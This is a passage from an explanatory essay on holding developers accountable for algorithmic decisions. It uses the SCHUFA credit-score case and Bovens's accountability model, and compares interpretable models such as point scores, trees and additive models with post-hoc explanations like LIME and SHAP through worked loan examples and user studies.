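# Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations as ways to hold developers accountable for algorithmic decisions

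## What does it mean for a developer to answer for an algorithm's decision?

Algorithmic accountability means making organisations answer for decisions they make with the help of algorithms. Lenders use algorithms to decide who gets credit, parole boards use them to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare agencies use them to choose whom to investigate. Much of the debate concerns two ways of keeping such systems open to challenge. One is to insist on interpretable models, whose calculations people can follow. The other is to accept models that nobody can follow and ask for post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has been trained.

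A dispute over a German loan shows how hard it can be to find someone who will answer for an algorithm's decision. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender turned down a woman, identified as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) reported, and described its method in broad terms. It refused to tell her which items went into the score or how much each weighed, because it considered these trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

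The lender could not have helped her much either. According to the German court that first heard the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low, but they generally do not have the details behind the score. The lender therefore could not explain its decision, while the company that produced the score could explain it but denied having made it. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018, lost there in June 2020 and went to court. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a score itself counts as a decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

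SCHUFA was the developer here, the organisation that designs and trains a decision-making model. The bank was the deployer, which uses the model to make or support decisions, and OQ was the decision subject, the person the bank made a decision about. A bank that builds its own scoring system is both developer and deployer. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) use "developer" for a collective that includes executives and the corporation itself as well as programmers. That seems right, since a manager who cuts testing time may contribute more to a bad decision than the programmer who wrote the code.

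### How a model comes to score a person

Suppose a credit agency has records of 100,000 past borrowers. Each record lists facts such as income and missed payments, and whether the person repaid. A training program looks for a formula that links the facts to the outcomes. It typically starts with a rough formula, compares the predictions with the actual outcomes, adjusts the numbers in the formula to reduce the errors, and repeats this until it meets a stopping rule. The finished formula is the model. When someone new applies, a second program uses the model to calculate a score from that person's facts, and the lender compares the score with a cut-off. The underlying assumption, in SCHUFA's case as in most others, is that a person will behave as similar people have behaved.

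Someone who read both programs would still miss much of what determines a score. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig point out in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability* that developers usually keep the parameter settings and the measure of quality outside the code, and that with some methods even the order of the training data changes the resulting model. They divide the work into eight phases, from deciding what the system is for, through collecting and cleaning data, to testing the model and checking it in use. Different people may be in charge of each phase. The developer has therefore made a long series of choices before an applicant appears, and others can hold it accountable for those choices.

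### Actor and forum

Many writers on algorithms borrow their idea of accountability from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever the actor must answer to, such as a court, regulator, auditor or journalist. The actor must inform the forum about its conduct and justify that conduct. The forum can question whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It can then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a ruined reputation.

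Bovens includes consequences in his definition of accountability, though others disputed this. He argues that unless consequences are possible, the actor is only handing out information, without commitment. He avoids the word "sanctions" because many ombudsmen have no formal power to punish but are still good at getting redress. For a similar reason, he denies that transparency amounts to accountability, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular forum examining it. A developer that publishes an interpretable model as a readable formula has provided material for the first step, but the questioning, judgement and consequences have to come from somewhere else. Even at that first step, OQ received only a partial account. She could not question the weights, and she depended on the commissioner and the courts for everything after that.

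Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, applies the definition to algorithms and argues that an algorithm's designers and users can be the actor but the algorithm itself never can, because it has no obligations, cannot respond to interrogation and cannot face consequences. Air Canada, however, once argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. This is one of 43 disputes that Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) analysed with Bovens's model in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. Philosophers discuss a related but more serious argument under the name "responsibility gap", the worry that nobody can control a self-learning system or foresee its behaviour well enough to deserve the blame.

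More often, developers point to their customers. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination lawsuit that it only provided a tool and that employers did the hiring. The court rejected the argument, though Pi and colleagues list the case as unresolved. SCHUFA likewise pointed to its customers in its reply to OQ. Such denials pose a problem for Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires the actor to feel obliged to come forward. Taken literally, a company could escape accountability by not feeling obliged. Johnson therefore prefers to treat accountability as a social practice that can be more or less developed. Even if a developer refuses a forum's demand for an explanation, the demand can help establish the norm that developers owe one.

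Johnson compares algorithms to bridges, for which the practice is more developed. After a bridge collapses, investigators ask whether the failed beam was flawed, the designers specified the wrong dimensions, the builders installed it badly or the operator allowed too much weight on the bridge. They can judge the answers because there are standards for making beams and calculating loads. In 2022, Johnson found few equivalents for selecting training data or deciding when a model is accurate enough, so a forum might hear a full and honest account from a developer and have no standard to judge it by.

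Even when the responsible organisation is clear, the responsible people may not be. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. So many people handle a decision that outsiders cannot work out who contributed what. A forum can respond by treating the whole organisation as the actor, or by making the person at the top answer for everyone. Bovens considers it fairer to judge individuals by their own contributions, but for algorithms this depends on traceability, meaning records that link a system's behaviour to who built it, how and why.

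Accountability differs from legal liability, which settles who pays for a harm. Accountability requires somebody to give reasons, and it also covers harms for which the law provides no payment. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez and Kortz, 2017) notes that under American product liability law, a person injured by a poor design can recover damages without any inquiry into how the company arrived at it. People can also hold someone accountable without first proving liability, as British students did in 2020 when they forced the withdrawal of an algorithm for grading A-levels, the national school-leaving exams.

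### What a forum needs to know

Forums such as parliaments, courts, auditors, professional bodies and consumer groups do not all want the same reasons. Each applies its own criteria, and an organisation may have to satisfy several of them at once. For algorithmic decisions, though, most of their questions are about whether the data about the person were right, whether the rule is acceptable, whether the system works, and who chose its design.

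The decision subject often starts with the data, as OQ did. Errors are likely wherever a system needs many inputs. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again, needs more than 130. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) considers the case where staff mistype 1 percent of entries. About 73 percent of forms (1 − 0.99^130) would then contain at least one error. To find and fix such an error, a person needs access to their own record and to someone with the power to correct it.

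A rule can be objectionable even when the data it uses is correct. The Dutch childcare benefits algorithm treated foreign or dual nationality as a risk factor, and checking individual files would not have fixed that. But people can only object to a rule if they know what it is. SCHUFA gave them that chance when it introduced a new score in March 2026. It says the score adds up points for twelve criteria, for a total between 100 and 999, and promises that people can work out their own score without statistical expertise.

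Complaints followed at once. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, describes some of them. One man wanted to know what his flat had to do with his finances. Another objected that the score counted the age of a person's oldest credit card, which he saw as a reward for living on credit. Someone else tried to correct the recorded age of his address and learned that he would first have to pay for an official certificate. vzbv chose striking cases from its advice centres, so they do not show how common such problems are. Still, OQ could not have made these arguments in 2018, because she did not know the criteria. The complaints also show that people can be left without a remedy even when the formula is published. Several said that SCHUFA answered specific questions with general remarks, or did not answer.

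It is harder to tell from a single case whether the system works, because a rule may predict better or worse than its appearance suggests. An auditor needs results from many people to see how often the predictions came true and whether the failures fell more heavily on one group. Some of this is possible without looking inside the model. Hauer and colleagues describe how an outsider can feed in artificial cases with known answers and compare the output with what the developer claimed.

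The formula is least helpful when a forum asks who chose the design, because it contains no names. The UK Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute recognise this in their list of six kinds of explanation, which Mittelstadt reproduces in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. The list covers the rationale for a decision, the data, fairness, safety and performance, social impact, and responsibility for developing and managing the system. Only the rationale is mainly about how the model reached its output. For the rest, a forum depends on records the developer made and kept. *Accountability Capture* (2025) accordingly counts any record-keeping as potential support for accountability if it helps someone give an account to a forum.

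### Complicated models and secret models

People call a model a black box when outsiders cannot follow it. Rudin separates black boxes that are too complicated for any human to comprehend from those that are proprietary. Deep neural networks, which pass each input through many layers of calculation, tend to be complicated, and a developer could publish every number in one without making it understandable. COMPAS is proprietary, but experts designed it by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could interpret it if its owner released it. SCHUFA's older score may have been both proprietary and too complicated, since the agency kept the weights secret and, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany's SCHUFA credit score system?*, used 250 criteria.

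The distinction matters because the remedies differ. An order to disclose would let people examine COMPAS but do little to explain a neural network. Requiring all models to be simple would not have helped OQ if SCHUFA could have kept the simple formula secret. Secrecy can delay a challenge for years, as it did in Idaho, where the state claimed that its formula for setting budgets under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, was a trade secret. The people whose budgets it had cut then argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. That argument won them a court order in 2017 to replace the formula. Pi and colleagues, who followed the dispute across fourteen years, found that the state had still not fully implemented the replacement.

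When a model's complexity makes it hard to hold its developer accountable, the developer can either replace it with an interpretable model or explain it. Ideally, a person can work through the interpretable model by hand (a simulatable model) or at least understand it part by part (a decomposable one). Rudin argues for replacement because an interpretable model's own calculation serves as the explanation and so cannot misdescribe the decision. A separate explanation must differ from the original model somewhere, or it could replace the model, and if the two agree 90 percent of the time, a decision subject cannot know whether her case is among the other 10 percent. A simple model can also be as accurate as a complex one. On data from Broward County in Florida, three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. Doshi-Velez and Kortz argue for explaining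 the model. They say that when the law requires people to give reasons, those reasons mostly have to show which factors mattered, whether changing one would have changed the result, and why two similar cases came out differently. Post-hoc methods are meant to provide such answers about a complicated model, so that society can keep whatever extra accuracy the complexity brings and the developer can keep its trade secrets. The two sides disagree about whether a forum can properly judge a developer from those answers when it cannot read the calculation they describe.

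## What makes a model simulatable or decomposable?

A forum that asks for an interpretable model must first decide what understanding one would involve. For years researchers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Lipton (2016) criticized this in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* and noted that researchers wanted interpretability for quite different reasons. He distinguished post-hoc explanation from transparency, which means some understanding of how the model itself works, and divided transparency into three levels: understanding the whole model, its separate parts, or the algorithm that trained it.

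### The whole model, its parts and its training

Simulatability, the strictest level, requires that a person be able to take the inputs and the parameters (the numbers fixed by training) and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. A developer and a court could still disagree widely, since ten additions and ten thousand are three orders of magnitude apart.

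He also points out that simulatability could refer to the total size of a model or to the work needed for one prediction. These can differ greatly in a decision tree, a branching series of questions where each path ends in a leaf that holds the prediction. A tree with ten yes-or-no questions on every path has 1,024 leaves, but an applicant can check her own refusal by answering just ten questions. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree treats some group badly may have to look at all 1,024 leaves.

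A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation makes sense on its own. For example, a question in a decision tree might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. In a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, each weight represents how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. A linear model with 5,000 weights can be decomposable without being simulatable, because someone could understand every weight and still be unable to calculate the output by hand in an afternoon.

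Decomposability depends on the inputs as well as the formula, so Lipton excludes models whose inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. He also warns that even plain weights can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get the vaccine. A developer can therefore change what a weight seems to mean by adding or dropping other inputs. A forum that reads the weights also needs to know which inputs the developer tried and rejected.

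Algorithmic transparency concerns the training algorithm. For a linear model, it is possible to prove that training will reach a single solution, even on new data. Deep neural networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote, although their training methods worked well in practice. An auditor with the original data and settings could in principle retrain a linear model and expect the same weights, which would expose any later tampering. Neither the proof nor the retraining would help a loan applicant understand why a lender had turned her down.

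Lipton concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature. A linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) similarly write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that people cannot simulate a system with too many rules, however simple each rule is, but can simulate a neural network with a single unit. A law requiring decision trees would therefore not guarantee that anyone could follow them.

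Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three levels as nested, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. On this view, a small tree has all three properties, but it stops being simulatable as it grows and stops being decomposable once its splits use complicated combinations of inputs. This nesting does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A bank could publish a score with three inputs called V1, V2 and V3, and applicants could calculate their scores in seconds without learning what had counted against them. When experts write a score by hand, as they did for COMPAS, there may be no training algorithm to understand. A forum therefore does better to check each level separately.

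### A loan refusal worked by hand

Imagine a lender that uses a score in which points count against the applicant. A late payment costs 2 points, and further late payments add nothing. Debt above 40 percent of income costs 1 point, and so does an account less than two years old. The lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more. In symbols:

score = 2L + D + A

L, D and A stand for late payment, debt and account age. Each is 1 if the applicant has the problem and 0 if not.

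One applicant has a single late payment, debt at 45 percent of her income and a five-year-old account. Her score is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, so the lender refuses her. She can check every step. If the lender has her income wrong and her debt is really 38 percent of it, her score falls to 2 and she gets the loan. She can also see that the age of her account did not count against her, so she need not argue about it.

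People who want to challenge the rule itself can check every case, because three yes-or-no facts allow only eight kinds of applicant. The lender refuses the three kinds that have a late payment together with high debt, a new account or both. It lends to everyone else, including a person who opened an account last month and owes 95 percent of income, as long as no payment has been late. A regulator might well object to that, and the applicant could not have discovered it from her own refusal.

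The score is clearly simulatable, but whether it is decomposable depends on definitions missing from the formula. The lender has to say whether a payment one day late counts, and whether income means before or after tax. Readers also can't tell from the formula why someone chose 40 percent as the threshold.

### Point scores

The lender's formula is a point score, and the general form is:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

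Each x is a fact about the person, and each w is the number of points for it. Developers sometimes choose the points by hand, or a program can search for small whole numbers with which the score misclassifies as few past cases as possible, with a penalty for every fact the score uses. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, also adds up weighted facts, but it allows fractional weights and turns the total into a probability. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the American credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression.

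A short point score is simulatable as long as its inputs are yes-or-no statements or broad bands. The bands are also its main weakness. The imaginary lender treats debt of 41 percent the same as debt of 95 percent, but a rise from 40 to 41 percent can lead it to refuse a loan.

How hard a formula is to follow depends on its operations as well as its length. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020) asked 334 people multiple-choice questions about randomly generated formulas. To measure simulatability, they mostly gave values for the variables and asked which number was closest to the output. To measure decomposability, they asked how the output behaved as one variable changed, for instance whether it stayed within bounds. They combined the share of correct answers and people's confidence in those answers into a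 score, then fitted an equation to predict it on a percentage scale. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the predicted score by about 0.9 points. Inserting a sine lowers it by about 4, and placing the sine directly inside another such function lowers it by more than 8.

The equation fitted the answers only loosely. The researchers also recruited largely through universities and a mathematics forum, so ordinary loan applicants would probably do worse. They pooled the questions about simulation with those about understanding the parts, so the equation cannot show which of the two a sine harms more. Still, the result supports using point scores, which require only addition and multiplication by small numbers.

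### Rule lists and trees

The same lender could write its policy as a list, which staff read from the top until a rule applies:

1. If there is no late payment, lend.
2. Otherwise, if debt is above 40 percent of income, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the account is less than two years old, refuse.
4. Otherwise, lend.

The applicant's case ends at rule 2 because she had a late payment and too much debt. The list gives the same decision as the point score for all eight kinds of applicant, and its reason is easier to state. But the full reason gets longer further down the list. When the lender refuses someone under rule 3, it is that the account is new and neither earlier rule applied. In a list of forty rules, someone whose case reached the last rule would have to check the other thirty-nine to be sure of the result.

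To keep a tree small, the training program can look for the one with the lowest cost, where:

cost = share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves

For a rule list, the penalty applies to the number of rules instead. The developer sets λ, the penalty for each extra leaf. If λ is 0.01 and there are 1,000 past borrowers, another leaf must correct more than ten mistakes to outweigh its penalty. A higher λ gives a tree that is easier to read but usually fits the past cases less well.

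Traditional programs build a tree greedily, picking the best available question at each step and never going back. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods, including Generalized Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, which searches for the best tree overall and proves that it has found it. The paper describes the resulting trees as smaller than greedy ones but slower to train. The proof could be useful to a forum because it rules out the excuse that the program missed a better tree. However, it holds only for the data, the λ and the yes-or-no questions that the developer supplied, so those choices remain open to challenge.

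Billa and colleagues give each model family a main label, calling trees simulatable and linear models decomposable. These labels are a poor guide to any particular model, since a tree can have 1,024 leaves and a linear model can have three weights. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues let the level depend on the model's size and inputs, which seems better. A small tree with plain questions is simulatable, while a large one is at most decomposable.

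### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

Point scores lose detail, and trees grow unwieldy when many facts each matter a little. A generalized additive model avoids both problems by replacing the points for each fact with a curve. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, applied a version with pairwise terms to hospital data. Its formula is:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

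E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a borrower defaults. The function g puts it on a scale where contributions add up, usually the logarithm of the odds. On the right, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a correction for one pair of inputs. On the log-odds scale, a total of 0 means a probability of 50 percent, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

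Suppose the imaginary lender switched to such a model, with a baseline of −2.2, which corresponds to a default rate of about 10 percent. Staff read from the curves that the applicant's late payment adds 1.2, her debt adds 0.5, and her five-year-old account subtracts 0.3. Having both a late payment and high debt adds another 0.3. The total is −0.5, which converts to a default probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 38 percent. Debt of 95 percent could now count for much more than debt of 41 percent, because the curve can keep rising.

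An explainable boosting machine is an additive model built by a procedure called boosting. The program starts with a flat curve for each input. It fits a very small tree to the remaining errors using one input, adds a fraction of that tree to the input's curve, moves on to the next input, and repeats this many times. Because each tree uses only one input, all the trees for that input add up to one curve that people can look at. The program then searches for pairs of inputs that account for some of the remaining error. Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of 1,035 possible pairs in their pneumonia model. A reader can view each pair as a heat map, which would be much harder with three inputs at once.

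These models are decomposable, but they are simulatable only when they have few terms. The pneumonia model had 56 terms, and Caruana and colleagues thought it reasonable to show experts all of them. They also built a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. For that model, they showed only the six largest contributions for each of three patients, and reported that the number of terms relevant to one patient is often below a hundred. As with a large tree, a person can examine one prediction much more easily than the whole model.

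Overlapping inputs make an additive model harder to interpret, as one of the three patients shows. The model gave this patient a 93 percent chance of returning, and the four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays ever and in the past twelve, six and three months. Together they added about 1.1 points, enough to triple the odds. Each term makes sense alone, but a stay last month counts in all four, so nobody can read the effect of one more stay from a single curve. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves reflect correlations and would change if a developer added or removed related inputs and retrained the model.

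The scale is also hard to understand, because few loan applicants think in logarithms of odds, and even probabilities confuse people. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study in which users estimated outcomes correctly in 10 percent of cases when given probabilities and in 46 percent when given natural frequencies, such as "38 out of 100".

### How researchers found an error in a pneumonia model

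In the mid-1990s, a large research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced readable rules, including one that said patients with asthma were less likely to die. This made no medical sense, but the pattern was real in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' death rate.

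The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which the researchers assumed contained the same error. They knew ways to fix it, such as leaving asthma out of the data, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive more intensive care and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers instead used logistic regression, which also had the asthma error but let them see and change the weight on asthma.

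Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on data about 14,199 patients from the project and found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, a problem the original team had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier. A developer can repair a term like this by setting it to zero or redrawing its curve by hand, without changing the rest of the model.

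Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the error. Hospitals had treated the test patients, whose records were held back from training, in the same way as the training patients, so a model scored better for rating asthma as protective. An auditor could have caught the error by feeding in two artificial patients who differed only in having asthma, in line with the outside tests that Hauer and colleagues describe, but only if the auditor already suspected asthma. With the additive model, a doctor could look through all 56 terms without suspecting anything in particular.

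Inspection also revealed oddities in the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patients had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had entered 0 for 91 percent of patients, apparently because they considered those rates normal.

The doctor still has to know enough to recognise a mistake. Caruana and colleagues could not explain why the risk of death jumped at about age 86. They wondered whether doctors treat people over 85 differently, or whether the jump was an artefact of the model. Errors in a credit model might be even harder to spot, since few people really know how, say, the age of a bank account should affect repayment.

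Whether a pattern is an error depends on what the deployer wants the model for. Caruana (2022) later pointed out that the unrepaired pneumonia model is good for health insurers, who need to predict outcomes under the care patients actually receive. It needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. A forum therefore cannot call the asthma term a fault until it knows what the developer built the model to do.

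### Can people use a model they can read?

The pneumonia researchers were experts looking for faults, whereas a caseworker more often has one person's file and a prediction to accept or reject. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 people recruited online, to test whether a readable model helps with that kind of task.

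Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a model. In the main design, some had a model with two inputs and others had one with eight. Some could see the formula, while others saw only the prediction. The two-input formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly every flat, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

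The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. The others guessed what a model would predict for each flat, then saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-input formula guessed the model's output most accurately, as expected of a simulatable model. People who could see the eight-input formula did worse than even those whose model's formula was hidden, apparently because seeing eight weights confused them more than it helped.

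Being able to simulate the model did not improve people's decisions. On ordinary flats, people with the clear two-input model followed it no more closely than people with the eight-input black box, although both groups would have done better to copy the model. The researchers also invented a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, which both models priced at about $1.5 million because they weighted bathrooms heavily. People who could see a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not. For a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two-input model's price was about $540,000 too high. Participants with no model priced that flat more accurately than participants with any model, and among those with a model, seeing the formula made estimates worse.

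A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. In a fourth, with 800 people, about half saw a warning when a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula again corrected the model less when there was no warning, but the difference was no longer significant among those who got one.

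Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the strange layout. This explanation fits all four experiments, but others are possible because the warning told everyone what they would otherwise have had to notice. The practical lessons are similar either way. The researchers suggest that deployers flag unusual cases, ask staff for their own judgement first, and perhaps hide the formula until someone requests it.

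Despite these results, readable formulas can still help people find errors. The researchers could see at once from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the three-bathroom flat. They say this would have been harder with a black box. An auditor who studies a model in advance is in much the same position as the researchers, while a caseworker who handles one file after another is closer to their participants.

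Newer studies also find that showing people a formula changes their behaviour less than hoped. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals and showed about half of them the curves of an additive model with six inputs. People who saw the curves were slightly more willing to use the model and made slightly smaller errors, but these differences could easily have been due to chance. Letting people adjust the model's predictions had a much clearer effect on their willingness to use it.

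Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. They deliberately trained an explainable boosting machine on too little data, so that it made errors such as predicting higher demand for bicycles in strong wind. They told 42 people that the model was imperfect, showed them its curves and gave them feedback on sixteen practice cases, half of which the model got badly wrong. On new cases, these people's predictions were off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model.

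The participants understood the model less well than this suggests. They answered 48 percent of questions about its behaviour correctly, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. They correctly identified the range of an input in which the model went wrong 33 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for guessing. Nobody in this small pilot study worked with a black box, so the improvement may have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling in the wind. The participants also knew in advance that the model made mistakes. Together with the effect of the warning in the flat experiments, this suggests that people correct a readable model better when they have a reason to distrust it.

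Simulating a model well is also limited evidence of understanding it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that people can predict a model's output by learning to associate a visible cue with an answer, without grasping the rule. A loan applicant might learn to associate late payments with refusal and guess right most of the time, but not realise that a late payment alone is not enough for a refusal.

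How well people can simulate a model also depends on whether they get weights or rules. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people a set of weights, a decision tree or a mixture of the two to help them predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms. The weights and trees only approximated the network, but people had to reason with them much as they would with a real point score or tree. Weights helped most with wine, where the inputs had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were nonlinear. People did much worse with a tree when they had to recall it than when they could look at it, but this was not true of weights.

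Participants also found it harder to reverse a prediction by changing one input than to work out the prediction. A refused borrower has to do the harder task if she wants to know what would get her the loan. With three yes-or-no facts, she can try changing each one, but with fifty curves she would probably need a program to do the search.

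## What does a post-hoc explanation reveal about the model?

A program can find a change that would get a refused borrower her loan even when nobody can read the lender's model. It only has to run the model on altered versions of her application and compare the results. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations, three well-known post-hoc methods, work roughly this way, but they alter the application differently and report different things about the results.

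The applicant from the previous section had a late payment, high debt and a five-year-old account. Suppose two lenders assess her with models that consider only the late payment and the debt. Model A refuses only people who have both problems, which matches the earlier point score for anyone with an established account. Model B refuses people who have either or both. In the table, 1 means a refusal and 0 means a loan.

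| Late payment | High debt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Both lenders refuse her, but both would lend to a reference applicant with neither fault. Correcting one fault would get her the loan under model A, while under model B she would have to correct both. A useful explanation would let her work out whether she needs to correct one fault or both.

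### Fitting a simple model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed imitating a black box with a simple model in the neighbourhood of one case. Their program, LIME, makes copies of the case with some features switched off at random, such as a text with some of its words missing. It runs the black box on each copy, gives more weight to copies that are close to the original, and fits a short linear model to the results. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises:

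Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the black box's output for copy z, and g(z) is the simple model's output. The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of features. The coefficients of g are the explanation.

The program switches off a fault by replacing the loan applicant's value with the reference applicant's. This allows only four versions of her application, so the program can use them all. Suppose it gives the original a weight of 1, each copy with one fault removed a weight of 0.5, and the copy with both removed a weight of 0.25. Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives each fault a coefficient of 0.67 under model A and 0.33 under model B. The coefficients are higher under A because removing one fault changes A's decision but not B's. But an applicant who received only one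 of these explanations would have nothing to compare it with.

The result also depends on the weighting. If all four versions counted equally, every coefficient would be 0.5 under both models. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare several weighting schemes and argue that nobody can say in advance which is best. They also point out that some features have no natural "off" setting. A lender cannot run its model on an applicant with no salary figure, so someone has to choose another salary for the comparison.

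The simple model does not match the black box exactly either. With the weights of a half and a quarter, it predicts 0.22 for someone with one fault under model A, but model A's actual output is 0. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They aim for an explanation that is faithful close to the case, and note that the program can estimate how faithful it is from the altered copies and report the result. A forum could reasonably ask for that estimate.

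Even an imperfect imitation of a model can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and it got 94 percent of the test messages right. LIME showed that it had classified one message partly by words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. As with the asthma error in the pneumonia models, accuracy testing missed the problem because the test data contained the same pattern.

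### Sharing out the credit for a decision

Game theorists have a formula for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built their method, SHAP, on this formula. The inputs are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's output and a baseline. The credit for input i is its Shapley value:

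φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have reference values. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

The program in effect starts with the reference applicant and swaps in the real applicant's facts one at a time, recording how much each swap changes the output. It repeats this in every possible order and averages the changes for each fact. Lundberg and Lee use an average over the data as the baseline, but a single reference applicant makes the arithmetic easier to follow. With two inputs there are two orders, so each fraction is ½.

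For model A:

late payment = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

high debt = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

For model B:

late payment = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

high debt = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5

Under model A, the late payment causes the refusal only if the program swaps it in after the debt, and under model B, only if the program swaps it in before the debt. Its average effect across the two orders is the same in both models, so the applicant gets an identical explanation from two lenders who would require different things of her.

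The calculation is correct. The values add up to exactly 1, the difference between her result and the reference applicant's. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They prove that, among methods that add up a separate credit for each input, only Shapley values combine it with two other properties: a missing input gets no credit, and an input's credit never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination. These are sensible rules for sharing credit, but the averaging removes the information the applicant wanted, which is how the two faults work together.

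In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish explanations that only identify the inputs behind a decision from those that also show how the model used them. A decision tree does both, while a list crediting each input with a share of the decision only identifies the inputs, however precise its numbers are. Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with someone who believes a creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. Separate weights for legs and wings cannot show that this person requires both conditions.

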